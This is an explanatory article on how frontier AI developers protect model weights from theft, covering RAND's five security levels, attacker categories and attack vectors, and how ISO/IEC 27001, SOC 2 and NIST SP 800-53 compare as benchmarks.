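# Security levels and information security standards as benchmarks for protecting AI model weights

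## What model weights are and what a security benchmark is for

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude consists of billions of these numbers and a fixed layout of arithmetic operations, called the architecture. The model's abilities depend on the values of the weights, and the same architecture filled with random numbers produces gibberish. The developer saves the trained weights as files. Anyone who gets a copy of these files can run the model on other machines without the developer's knowledge or the restrictions it places on its customers.

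Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of their time, therefore guard these files, and lawmakers, researchers and the companies' own security staff want to know whether the protection is good enough. A security benchmark is an agreed standard for judging that. (In most writing about AI, "benchmark" instead means a test of a model's abilities.) Several candidates exist, and their backers disagree about what to measure.

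### What a thief gets

Much of the discussion goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation in California, on what it would take to protect the weights. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. For GPT-4, it cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU-year is one specialised processor working for a year), a reported training cost of 78 million dollars and a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the reported training cost was nearly 200 million dollars. By stealing the weights, a rival could avoid paying for all of this again.

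The thief still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running a finished model. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or about 750 words of English. Machines that can hold a frontier model in memory are expensive, so a hobbyist with a laptop could not run one, but a group with the money to rent servers probably could. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many employees have to know it to do their work. A thief who lacks it may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

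This comparison also helps explain why people try to write benchmarks for weights in particular. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they never have sole control of it. Know-how about training is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, as RAND observed in a later study of how to protect such "algorithmic insights". A company can, however, gather its weights in a few places and secure them there. Most people who use a model also don't need to read the weight files, because the company can give them the model's answers through an interface that makes copying the weights hard.

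The size of the weights also helps the defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and RAND expected them to grow. Sending one terabyte out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives a watchful security team time to notice. Size helps less if the thief can carry the weights out on a disk.

Against this stands the number of copies. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

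- the machines that train it
- the research environment, where staff experiment on the trained model and adjust it further (fine-tuning)
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the public API, the online interface through which customers send requests
- the premises of a customer who runs the model independently of the developer.

Each kind of copy needs different protection. A company could in principle disconnect its stored weights from the internet, but the servers behind a public API have to stay online for customers, which limits how far the company can isolate them. When weights are on a customer's premises, the developer depends on someone else's security. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, however well the others are protected. RAND includes such copies in its list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing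 an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

### Why theft matters to the public as well as the owner

The owner's loss is the easier one to see, and at least one company has acted to prevent it. In the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the start of training on a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the delay at more than a month. Companies use the risk section of such a filing to list whatever might go wrong, so the disclosure is poor evidence of how good the safeguards now are. It does suggest that Anthropic thought them worth the delay, since the company also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

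The public has a stake in weight security because some safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. As long as customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system under the company's oversight. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards are then "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose weights companies publish, but the same reasoning applies to stolen weights.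 Some refusals come from training and so remain part of the model, but people have found ways to remove those as well.

How much harm a theft would cause depends on the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A stolen copy would run without any of those safeguards that operate on the developer's servers. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and the public-safety case for protecting weights carries the same uncertainty.

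In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alexandra Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna argued that theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper notes that few cases of weight theft are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained much more often of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of theirs without access to the weights.

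RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4.

A short list of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

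Weights that a developer publishes on purpose fall outside the subject, because guarding one copy of a model achieves nothing once anyone can download it. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts that after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the weights of later Llama models, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while promising to secure the frontier weights it had not released. Whether companies should publish weights is a separate and contested question. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Weight security also excludes other threats, such as tampering with a model, knocking it offline, or misusing it through an ordinary customer account. Distillation is a borderline case, which RAND includes because the thief ends up with something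 close to the original model.

### Three jobs for a benchmark

If the five companies answer Khanna's letters, each with its own list of protective measures, someone will have to judge the answers. A security benchmark could help in three ways.

A security benchmark could set a minimum that every developer of sufficiently capable models has to meet. A regulator would set the requirements, or the companies would agree on them, and each developer would pass or fail. This works only if the requirements are clear enough for an inspector and a company to agree on whether the company meets them. Other dangerous or sensitive industries have such arrangements. To draw lessons for AI, RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards.

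A benchmark could also let outsiders compare companies, provided the companies use the same scale and report on the same scope. A firm that reports only on its training cluster is hard to compare with one that reports on every copy of its weights. Many developers have published policies that promise stronger security as their models grow more capable, but a promise of "strong" security is of little use to readers who cannot tell what the word covers. RAND observed that general security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can reach wildly different ideas of what is enough. It thought this was reasonable where a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem where a breach would hurt many others.

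The most ambitious use of a security benchmark is to predict whether an attack would fail. The benchmark then has to specify the attacker's budget and methods, and the result can only be a probability. Predicting an outcome is also separate from requiring it. RAND presents its benchmarks as a rough guide to the likely outcome of a given set of measures, and leaves open which outcome a developer ought to reach.

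These jobs call for different kinds of benchmark. A fixed list suits the minimum and the comparison, because everybody can check the same items. Prediction depends on how a particular company has built its systems, which no fixed list can anticipate in full. According to RAND, a company may follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one may lead it to focus on the list instead of its own weak points.

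### The vocabulary, with one example

The terms come from ordinary information security. For example, a developer may require that nobody open the weights alone. An engineer who needs access files a request, and a second authorised person must approve it before the system releases anything. RAND calls this multiparty authorization and recommends it for developers who want protection against criminal syndicates and insider threats. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps someone else steal them.

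Two-person approval is a control, meaning a specific protective measure. It makes some thefts harder, because a bribed engineer or an outsider with one employee's stolen password must also recruit or deceive a second employee. It does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a server where the rule does not apply.

A control catalogue is a full list of controls from which organisations choose. It might contain hundreds of entries, such as two-person approval, and no organisation would be expected to adopt them all. A baseline is a standard selection from the catalogue for organisations with broadly similar needs. A baseline for office computers could sensibly leave out two-person approval, because people would get little done if they needed a colleague's approval to open each file.

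An overlay adapts such a selection to one kind of system. An overlay for servers that hold model weights would probably restore two-person approval and specify which files need it, who may act as the second approver, and whether a program that loads the weights many times a day needs approval each time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper for them in August 2025. In an outline of one overlay, for organisations that use or fine-tune AI systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the agency's "moderate" baseline in place, so the overlay can deal with what is particular to AI.

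Certification is a statement by an accredited body that an organisation meets a given standard. If a developer has committed to two-person approval for access to the weights as part of meeting the standard, the certifier can ask to see the rule and some evidence that staff follow it. An attestation is an independent accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls. The accountant might check a sample of past access requests and report any that did not have two people's approval. Neither the certifier nor the accountant tries to steal the weights. To test whether an attacker could, a company hires penetration testers or a red team, who attack its systems with permission and report how far they got.

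### Four positions

There are roughly four views on how to judge a frontier developer's protection of its weights. Some people rate the protection by the attacker it could probably stop, as RAND did in 2024 with its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Others rely on established standards used in many industries, chiefly ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53. A third group writes lists of controls specifically for weights. RAND did this in 2026 for SL3, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) did it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. Sceptics argue that a developer could satisfy any of these and still not have shown that its weights would survive a determined attempt to steal them.

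## RAND's five security levels, which rate protection by the attacker it could stop

RAND's five security levels are based on who might try to steal the weights. The team published an interim report in 2023 and the full report in May 2024. When the interim report came out, co-author Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that he worried less about what models could already do than about what future models could do. He thought it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years.

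In the full report, the team developed the levels by sorting attackers into five categories, listing ways to steal weights, estimating how likely each category was to succeed with each method, and choosing protective measures to match. The team relied heavily on interviews with experts, 32 according to the method chapter and 31 according to the conclusion. The method chapter lists 14 senior staff of frontier companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

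Nearly half of the interviewees worked for the kind of company that the levels rate. These interviewees know the systems better than most outsiders, but their employers would have to pay for the protections the levels require. The team also used published research and records of past attacks. It did not test the levels by attacking companies that had reached them, so they are organised expert opinion about what would work.

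### Five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five categories, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. The definitions cover the attackers' number and skill, their time and money, and what they have in place before they start.

| Category | People | Time and budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
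| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major infrastructure but no access, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
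| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in the categories below it. The figures mark points on a continuous scale, and the names are only examples of who might fall into a category. For example, a criminal gang with a hundred skilled people and a state's protection would count as OC4.

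The budgets cover only the operation itself. An exploit that gives control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it for much less. The definitions therefore treat existing infrastructure separately from the budget.

OC4 and OC5 differ partly in how much a state wants the weights. According to RAND, the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few operations they consider most important. The same agency could fall into either category, depending on the target. For comparison, RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

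OC3 awkwardly combines criminal syndicates with insiders. A syndicate has skill and money but starts outside the company. A disgruntled senior researcher may have little of either but already work with the weights. RAND grouped them because it thought a robust defence against either would take a similar level of investment. The defences overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets of measures.

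### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The team then compiled 38 attack vectors, which fall into nine groups. It included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that had never become public.

Four groups, with 15 vectors between them, are mostly familiar digital attacks. An attacker can:

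- run unauthorised code on the company's machines
- use existing credentials, such as an employee's password
- undermine the access control system itself
- bypass the main security system.

Several ways of running unauthorised code involve zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. RAND treats having many zero-days as a separate vector from finding one or two, because a defender can contain an attacker with two far more easily than one with fifty. A state may be able to collect many. China, for example, requires people who discover flaws to tell the state before they tell the vendor. A forgotten copy of the weights belongs to the last group of attack vectors. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

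Five attack vectors are specific to AI, including distillation, flaws in machine-learning software, and model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from many of the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Opinions among RAND's experts on extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

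The other 18 vectors mostly take place outside ordinary computer security:

- Three give an attacker unexpected access to data or networks, for example through wiretaps or by picking up the electrical signals that computers emit.
- Seven involve physical access, from leaving an infected USB stick in a car park to a military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.
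- Three run through the supply chain. Thieves reached the customer data of the retailer Target by first breaking into the company that serviced its heating and ventilation.
- Five use people: bribery, extortion, placing a trained candidate in the company, gaining leverage over the company as a whole, and obtaining access with its leaders' approval.

A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state. RAND points out that an employee who wants AI to advance more slowly might respond to a stranger who claims the same goal. People who know little about espionage therefore tend to underestimate how often this approach would work.

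The breadth of the list matters for the levels because strong protection against one group of attacks does not make up for weak protection against another. A bribed employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent software security.

### How likely each attack is to succeed

For each vector, the experts estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed. They used a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering 20 percentage points. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the team settled on what it called the "center of mass" of their opinions. It ignored any claim that known cases contradicted.

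To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what RAND asked the experts to assume:

- One operation attacks one company.
- The company is an average technology firm with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the company has that defence.
- The attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remain.
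- The attacker has to be willing as well as able. Plenty of states could storm a data centre, but few would accept the consequences.
- The score describes the member of the category who is best at that attack.

RAND's scores assume a single operation, which makes some attacks look less dangerous than they are. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success earns the lowest score, but if ten such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall risk, but the scores do not include this effect.

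The assumption that the victim has basic protection matters more for the levels, because the scores don't measure how the same attackers would do against a company at SL3 or SL4. When RAND says that an SL3 system can "likely thwart" a crime syndicate, it relies on the experts' judgement of the whole set of measures, because that result can't be calculated from the scores.

The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and more about digital attacks than about espionage or physical break-ins. RAND also gives reasons to think the scores are too low. States keep their best methods secret, often for years, and some are presumably unknown to everyone interviewed. The analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government is willing to use its powers to get the weights would have a harder time protecting them. The scores also date from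 2024, and RAND marked all five AI-specific attacks as liable to change very quickly.

### From scores to levels

For each attack, RAND identified the weakest category of attacker with a score above 1, meaning more than a 20 percent chance of success. It placed the measures against that attack in the security level with the same number. If the weakest such category is OC3, for example, the countermeasures go into SL3 and every higher level.

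Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so the rule puts measures against it in SL3. At that level, RAND asks for background checks on all employees, repeated screening of those with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. To support this, RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of convicted employees who had taken data out, which found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

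An attacker needs more patience to place a trained agent among the job applicants. This attack scores 1 for the three weakest attacker categories, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so under the rule it calls for SL4. At that level, RAND asks for an insider threat programme as strict as the US government's rules for classified data. For people with direct access to the weights, it asks for a programme comparable to the government's reliability programme for nuclear weapons staff.

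Flaws in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware on which a model runs, are harder to assign to a security level. The stack includes widely used packages such as PyTorch and the drivers for GPUs. Developers often build it quickly from many outside components, any of which may contain a flaw. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read another's GPU memory, which might include weights. In a press release, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the stack, and the most sophisticated state a more than 80 percent chance.

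An amateur's score is therefore 1, so the rule demands no specific defence at SL1. The most capable states score 5, so SL5 must have one at the latest. In the finished benchmarks the defences start well before that and become stricter:

- At SL3, any code that touches the weights must use as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established and highly trusted.
- At SL4, devices with access may run only software from an approved list. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software, so a developer would have to secure them at great effort or build its own.
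- At SL5, a developer may use only software that it builds itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

The rule gives a starting point for each attack, and the experts decided how far the defence should go at each later level. They also adjusted the result to account for how measures work together and the need for backups when one fails. RAND says that it did not follow a strict formula, and some measures appear at a different level from the one the rule gives. Poorly protected extra copies of the weights score 2 even for amateurs, so the rule would call for a defence at SL1. But SL1 only expects employees to keep sensitive data on company systems, and the duty to prevent stray copies or search for them begins at SL2.

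RAND counts eight of the 38 attack vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though a summary graphic in the same report shows about a dozen. A company that fears only criminals doesn't need defenses against these attacks, and its security team may never have thought about them.

### What each level requires

The measures for a level are what RAND calls its benchmark. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below.

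| Level | What a system at this level can do | Most telling measures added | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs (OC1) | Encrypt the weights; log who opens them; keep them mainly with a standard cloud provider; require a second login factor for sensitive access | No requirement |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; control stray copies; require hardware security keys; hire outside penetration testers | No requirement |
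| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Replace direct access to the weights with interfaces that hinder copying; require two people to approve changes to sensitive code; run an insider threat programme; give an elite red team the system's design and employee credentials | Two |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Separate weight storage physically; limit its output in hardware; use confidential computing; employ a security team of about 100 | Four |
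| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Use a completely isolated network or special tamper-resistant devices; post armed guards; let nobody work with the system alone | Eight |

RAND says that systems at SL1 through SL4 can likely stop the attackers they are rated against, but it says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. Experts disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels.

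A company can largely reach SL1 by using modern software and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level, so a single bribed engineer could still steal the weights from a developer at SL2.

Many measures appear at several levels, in stricter forms at higher ones. At SL1, a company has two weeks to install a software update on its devices, or a month in difficult cases. At SL2, the limit is a week for personal devices and three weeks for the systems that serve customers. For critical security updates, SL3 cuts these limits to two days and a week. The required security team also grows. SL3 requires at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. SL4 requires about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience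 of attackers as capable as states.

SL3 also introduces independent security layers. Two layers are independent if each would keep the weights safe even after an attacker had completely broken the other. Two security programs on the same operating system would probably fail this test, because one flaw in the operating system could defeat both. A copy-resistant interface and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building might pass. At SL3, testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they count the whole system as failed.

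The number of layers doubles at each level because stronger attackers have more zero-days and more methods nobody expects. Two layers can withstand an occasional unexpected attack, but a state with dozens of zero-days might get through both, so RAND asks for four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The exact numbers look more like a rule of thumb than a calculated result.

The demands on a company rise quickly with each level. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, the company vets its investors, and any change to the code that guards the weights waits at least 24 hours so that several people can review it and object. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before starting on the next, but a company that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest.

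In 2024, developers had yet to take many of the measures needed for security levels well below SL5. The RAND press release listed several urgent measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, outside red teams and insider threat programmes. It said that none of these was widely implemented, but that all were feasible within a year.

### How the strictest measures work

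Even a careful company has to let some people use the weights. Much of SL3 to SL5 consists of ways to do this without letting them copy the weights.

At SL3, nobody has ordinary read access to the weight files, and staff use what RAND calls permitted interfaces. The interface for customers accepts text and returns only the model's output. For trusted researchers who adjust the model, RAND suggests two functions that let them work without seeing the weights. One runs an input through the model and returns the last layer's results, and the other traces corrections back from that layer to the input.

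The security team has to make sure that nobody can misuse such a function. This is hard because even a function that returns a single weight per request could let an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

Some researchers need to run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests letting them upload whatever they like to a server that can send only a little data back. In its example, the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so sending a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests a more flexible limit of one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need more than 80 years to take a terabyte, but 50 compromised accounts working together would need 20 months.

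Thieves may also need much less than the whole file. A copy rounded to four bits per weight still performs decently, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the 50 accounts would need two months. RAND's examples are also not quite consistent. It suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size a year, or ten gigabytes for a terabyte of weights, but the quota allows a single researcher twelve.

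Researchers with more open-ended needs could work in a sealed room, on computers without any outside connection. They could look at anything they wanted but leave only with what they remembered or had on paper. This costs more and is hard to offer to a large staff. Much existing software for debugging models or studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so researchers could no longer use it as they do now. SL3 also allows at most 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights.

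At SL4 the output limit covers every connection to the protected machines, and the company builds it into the hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity, so an intruder who takes over the software still cannot exceed it. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5 percent of the weights' size a year but says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is about 1.6 kilobytes a second for each protected installation, which is very little for a busy public service. Some of the experts thought such limits would severely harm legitimate use.

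Confidential computing deals with a weakness in encryption. A company can encrypt its weights on disk and while it moves them, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and an intruder on that machine can then read them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot look into. For weights, RAND sets three conditions:

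- The protected area must withstand physical tampering. The GPU versions available in 2024 did not.
- The key that unlocks the weights must originate in the protected area and never leave it.
- The protected area must run only code that the company has audited and signed in advance, and the code may release nothing except the model's answers.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would make weights much more secure. They also thought it was feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

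SL5 also requires keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anything that leaves the network needs approval from several people, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. This isolation is hard to maintain. Operators of classified US government networks test whether their isolated systems really are isolated, and one expert told RAND that they found about 300 unintended communications a year.

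A company cannot sell access to a model that has no outside connection, so for models that customers use, RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that store secret keys and use them on request without releasing them, and they guard some of the internet's most sensitive keys. The new devices would hold the weights, run and adjust the model, and have no function for handing the weights over. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It left open how the devices would share weights during training and how to stop customers from working out the weights from the model's answers.

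### The case for rating by attacker

RAND argues for the levels because it objects to frameworks that let each company define its own requirements. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer's idea of adequate security is reasonable, because publishing its full analysis of possible attackers would help those attackers. The levels give developers and outsiders a common set of attackers to refer to. A government can then tell a company which attackers it is worried about, and the company can find out roughly what stopping them would involve.

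By 2024, AI companies' own policies often named the kind of attacker that a model's protection should stop, but they contained no concrete plans for the security measures. RAND aligned its levels with these policies and offered a rough blueprint for the measures. Frontier developers have similar systems to protect, so a detailed list makes more sense for them than for industry in general.

I find the argument about outsiders the strongest of these.

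A company that picks its own attackers can pick ones it already knows how to stop. A shared scale makes that choice visible, but it still depends on experts' estimates of what attackers can do. If the experts misjudged what a state can do, a government and a company could agree on a level that doesn't provide the protection they expect.

RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. A company may achieve the same result in a different way, so one missing measure proves little. RAND thinks the benchmarks are more useful for spotting a company that broadly falls short. The upper levels refer to government security standards as a source of measures, but RAND does not ask for certification.

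RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adapts the approach to the know-how behind models. It keeps the five categories of attacker and lists 44 attack vectors. RAND is similarly cautious about this version, which it calls descriptive. It estimates what a company would probably need if it wanted or had to keep a given insight from a given attacker.

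SL5 was not achievable when RAND defined it in 2024. RAND did not think that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. It left measures that would need entirely new research out of SL5, but several of the measures it included did not yet exist. It expected companies to need help from the national security community to put them all in place. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav, reports that some measures, such as the special hardware and the fully isolated networks, could take five years.

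## Rating protection by established standards (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53)

No organization certifies RAND's security levels, so a developer that claims SL3 is reporting its own judgement or that of a consultant it chose. For the older security standards, trained assessors evaluate the company and produce a document that customers can ask for. Companies in many industries used these standards long before protecting model weights became a concern, and none of the three main ones (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53) mentions weights. The three differ mostly in who chooses the protective measures.

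| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A standard for running a security programme | A type of accountant's report | A catalogue of controls, with standard selections from it |
| Who picks the controls | The company, after its own risk assessment | The company, to meet general criteria | NIST proposes a selection, and the organisation adjusts it |
| Who checks | An accredited certification body | An independent accounting firm | Assessors whom the organisation or its government customer appoints |
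| What results | A certificate valid for three years | A confidential report with an opinion | An assessment report and, for US government systems, an official's permission to operate |

### ISO/IEC 27001

The international standard ISO/IEC 27001, whose latest edition is from 2022, sets requirements for an information security management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company decides what to protect and checks that it is protected.

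A developer that wants ISO/IEC 27001 certification first sets the scope, which can be the whole company or a single product. It then assesses the risks to the information within that scope, estimating how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The developer itself decides how much risk is acceptable. For every risk above that level, it chooses a treatment, usually one or more controls.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, from background checks and locked server rooms to encryption and the handling of software flaws. A company has to compare the controls it has chosen with this list to make sure it hasn't overlooked any it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, why they are needed, whether they are in place, and why any Annex A controls were left out. The company may also add controls of its own.

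The auditors usually review the documents first, then return to check, through interviews and records, whether staff follow them. The certification body visits again at least once a year until the certificate expires after three years. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that the certification body audits competently.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence that a company has a working process and has put in place the controls it chose. It is much weaker evidence that the company could stop any particular attacker. For example, a developer could decide that preventing a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights would cost too much, and have its management accept the risk in writing. An auditor could object if the assessment was careless or inconsistent, but the standard sets no minimum for how strong an attacker the company must resist. A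 rival that spent heavily on defending against the same threat would receive the same certificate. The statement of applicability and the risk assessment would show the difference, but companies rarely publish them.

### SOC 2

SOC 2, a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, applies to companies that provide services to other companies. It is meant to let customers rely on one audit instead of sending their own inspectors.

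In a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the Trust Services Criteria. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the company decides whether to include the others, even confidentiality, the category closest to keeping weights secret.

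The criteria set objectives and leave companies to choose how to meet them. One objective, for example, is to grant and remove access according to people's roles, and two developers may meet it with very different controls.

A Type I report covers one date. The accountant judges whether the company designed its controls suitably and had them in place on that day. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and also addresses whether the controls worked throughout, which the accountant checks by testing samples. For example, if the company claims that a manager approves every new access right, the accountant might pick 25 from the period and ask for the approvals. The report lists each test with its result, including any exceptions.

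A SOC 2 Type II report is more informative than a Type I report, but auditors often test only a sample, which can miss rare failures. If 2 percent of access rights had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. That hardly matters to a customer who wants to know whether the company generally follows its rules, but it matters more for model weights, because one unapproved access right could be enough to copy them.

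A SOC 2 audit results in an accountant's opinion, with no pass mark and, strictly speaking, no certificate. The opinion can be favourable, favourable with reservations, or adverse, and even a favourable report may contain exceptions that would worry a careful reader. Companies normally show the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, and the public usually sees just a badge on a website.

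In a SOC 2 report, the accountant gives reasonable assurance that the company's controls would let it keep its commitments to customers and meet its own requirements for the system. If a thief copied the weights but not customer data, the developer might not have broken any of those commitments. The audit may therefore not cover protection of the weights unless the developer lists it among its requirements.

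### NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is NIST's control catalogue. The current version, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. NIST wrote it for all kinds of computing, from cloud services to weapons systems.

The standard selections of controls are in a companion volume, NIST's SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An organisation chooses among them by rating the harm that would follow if the information in a system leaked, if someone altered it, or if the system went down. It rates each as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating sets the level for the whole system. For a store of frontier weights, a developer might rate the harm from an outage as low, if other copies exist, and the harm from alteration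 as moderate. If it rates the harm from a leak as high, the store needs the high baseline.

The low baseline has 149 controls and the high one has 370, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a website that reproduces the catalogue. US federal agencies must start from these baselines for most of their systems, and other organisations may use them voluntarily. National security systems use a separate selection of controls. The US Department of Defense (2025) has adapted this selection for AI in a guide that leaves system owners to decide which of the listed controls to apply.

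NIST calls a baseline a starting point for organisations to tailor. They may add controls for specific threats, or replace a control they cannot implement if they explain why the substitute is adequate and accept the remaining risk. Many controls also leave a value for the organisation to set. For example, the control on repairing software flaws requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it chooses, whereas RAND's levels specify the period.

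Another companion, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess the controls. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the mechanisms. For software updates, they might read the policy, ask an administrator how it works, and check which versions a sample of servers is running. They record whether the organisation satisfies each part of the control.

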